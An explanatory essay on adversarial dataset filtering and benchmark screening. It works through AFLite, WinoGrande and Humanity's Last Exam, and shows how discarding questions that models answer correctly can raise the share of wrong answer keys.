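
A good model usually disagrees with a wrong answer key. Suppose a share $e$ of the questions in a pool have a wrong answer in the key. A model answers a properly keyed question correctly with probability $a$, and it never happens to match a wrong key. If a team discards every question the model "gets right", the share of wrong answers among the rest is

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-a)}.$$

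With $e = 5\%$, this share is about 10% if the model is right half the time, 21% if it is right 80% of the time and 34% if it is right 90% of the time. A more accurate screening model therefore leaves a higher share of errors, even though the team has added none.

One of AFLite's own tests seems to show the opposite. In the artificial data with the widest gap between the circles, Le Bras and colleagues flipped the labels of some points that carried the planted features, and AFLite removed most of them. But AFLite deletes a point only if its classifiers predict the recorded label, which was wrong for these points. The classifiers were linear and couldn't separate the circles, so they must have predicted the wrong labels from the planted features.

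The test therefore shows that AFLite can remove errors that a cue predicts. A hurried worker who marks every hypothesis containing "not" as a contradiction would produce such errors. If a worker clicks the wrong button at random, no cue predicts the label, and AFLite will tend to keep the example. Mislabelled examples have low confidence on data maps for the same reason.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

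Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions released in 2025. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) rejected questions that the models of the time could answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to stump the models and that about 13,000 of the resulting questions went on to human reviewers. A multiple-choice question passed if the models did worse than random guessing on average.

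According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025, using its own literature-search agent and independent experts. They judged that peer-reviewed literature contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports the first figure as about 29%, and adds that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

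The organisers had expected some errors, and Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, had already offered rewards for reports of major ones. After the audit, the organisers ran their own checks and revised their preprint to give an error rate of 18%, which is still high for an answer key. The two estimates may differ partly because each side drew the line between wrong and debatable answers in a different place. The exam also accepted questions based on unpublished research, so a conflict with the published literature doesn't always prove an answer wrong.

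Ríos blames the rule that models had to fail each question. This is plausible, but the audit didn't cover questions that models had answered correctly, so it can't separate the effect of screening from careless writing or hasty review. A rough calculation suggests that screening could account for much of the problem. About 19% of the attempts passed screening. If every wrongly keyed question passed and the reviewers caught none of them, an initial error rate of 5.4% would rise to 29% after screening, and 3.3% would rise to 18%. The initial rates would have to be higher if the reviewers caught some errors. The 70,000 attempts may also include repeated tries at the same question, which would make the true pass rate higher than 19%.

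### Knowledge that filtering may remove

Even a filter that worked perfectly might remove things a model ought to know. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that readers rely on default assumptions because writers leave so much out. They cite estimates that a text states only 12% of the information it conveys. Readers need these defaults, but they also need to be able to drop them when the context calls for a different answer. In Schwartz and Stanovsky's 2022 example, the sensible answer to "Who is the president of the United States?" was Joe Biden without further context, Donald Trump if the context was the year 2019, and Josiah Bartlet if it was the first season of *The West Wing*.

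Common sense also consists largely of default assumptions, for example that elephants are taller than zebras and that people are happy to receive gifts. There are exceptions, but a model trained on a dataset in which the zebra was taller half the time would learn nothing about which animal is usually taller. Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that full balancing would be undesirable even if it were possible.

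Schwartz and Stanovsky concede that a dataset could balance out the general claim that Biden is president and still teach that he was president in 2022. They also concede that defaults can mislead, as when people take Istanbul for the capital of Turkey because it is the largest city, and they think models should not use social stereotypes as defaults. When the context is insufficient, they suggest, a model might do better to ask for more or decline to answer. RoBERTa did neither when they gave it a review whose writer was greatly surprised that a film differed from expectations. It labelled the review positive with 99.99% confidence, although the surprise could have been unpleasant.

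Gardner and colleagues' competency argument supports the opposite conclusion. If the elephant is taller in every question, a model can pass without reading the text, so a test of reading should not reward answers based on that default alone.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Schwartz and Stanovsky mainly address what a model learns in training, and a balanced test doesn't penalise knowledge. Suppose half of the passages in a test describe ordinary elephants and half describe a baby elephant beside a full-grown zebra. A model that knows elephants are usually bigger than zebras, but also reads the passage, can answer correctly every time.

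The conflict is real when a question omits the fact that decides its answer, as many WinoGrande questions do. The sentence about Robert and Samuel, for example, omits the fact that a person who wakes later has less time before school. A filter may delete such a question because the filtering model has learned the fact that the question is meant to test.

There is little direct evidence of how much knowledge is lost through filtering. On the world-knowledge part of NLI Diagnostics, RoBERTa did worse after training on filtered SNLI than after training on a random subset of the same size. This fits the objection that filtering removes knowledge, but RoBERTa did even worse after training on all of SNLI, which includes the examples AFLite deleted.

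### Filtering the training set, the test set or both

How far these side effects matter depends on which part of the data a team filters.

| Part filtered | Useful comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Models trained on filtered, random and full data, on the same independent test | Whether the selection improves the trained model |
| Test set | Models trained on the same data and unrelated to the filtering model | How they handle examples that the filtering model found hard |
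| Both | Different models or training methods on the new dataset | Which of them does best on that dataset |

Le Bras and colleagues' gains on HANS came from filtering only the training set. Test data for this kind of comparison should come from outside the original collection, because the cues that filtering was supposed to remove still predict labels in SNLI's own test set. A model that relies less on those cues could lose accuracy there.

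Filtering only the test set leaves the trained models unchanged, so the lower scores don't mean that any model has become worse. Nor do they estimate accuracy on the original collection. A team can avoid that confusion by also reporting accuracy on the deleted examples. If the filter keeps a share $s$ of the test set, then

$$\text{accuracy on the full test} = s \times \text{accuracy on kept} + (1-s) \times \text{accuracy on deleted}.$$

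HLE has no such second score. According to its *Nature* paper, the low scores are partly by design, and small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%, while GPT-5, released after the exam, scored 25.3%. GPT-5's score shows that a newer model can answer some of the questions earlier models got wrong, but not how often it would succeed on expert questions in general.

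When a team filters both the training and test sets, as Le Bras and colleagues did to get RoBERTa's 62.6%, several things change at once. The model has fewer training examples and different cues to learn from, and the test is harder and has more disputed labels. To separate the effects of filtering each set, researchers can train one model on the full data and another on the filtered data, then score both on both test sets. Sakaguchi and colleagues made part of this comparison for WinoGrande by training RoBERTa with and without the deleted problems and testing it on the same filtered problems each time.
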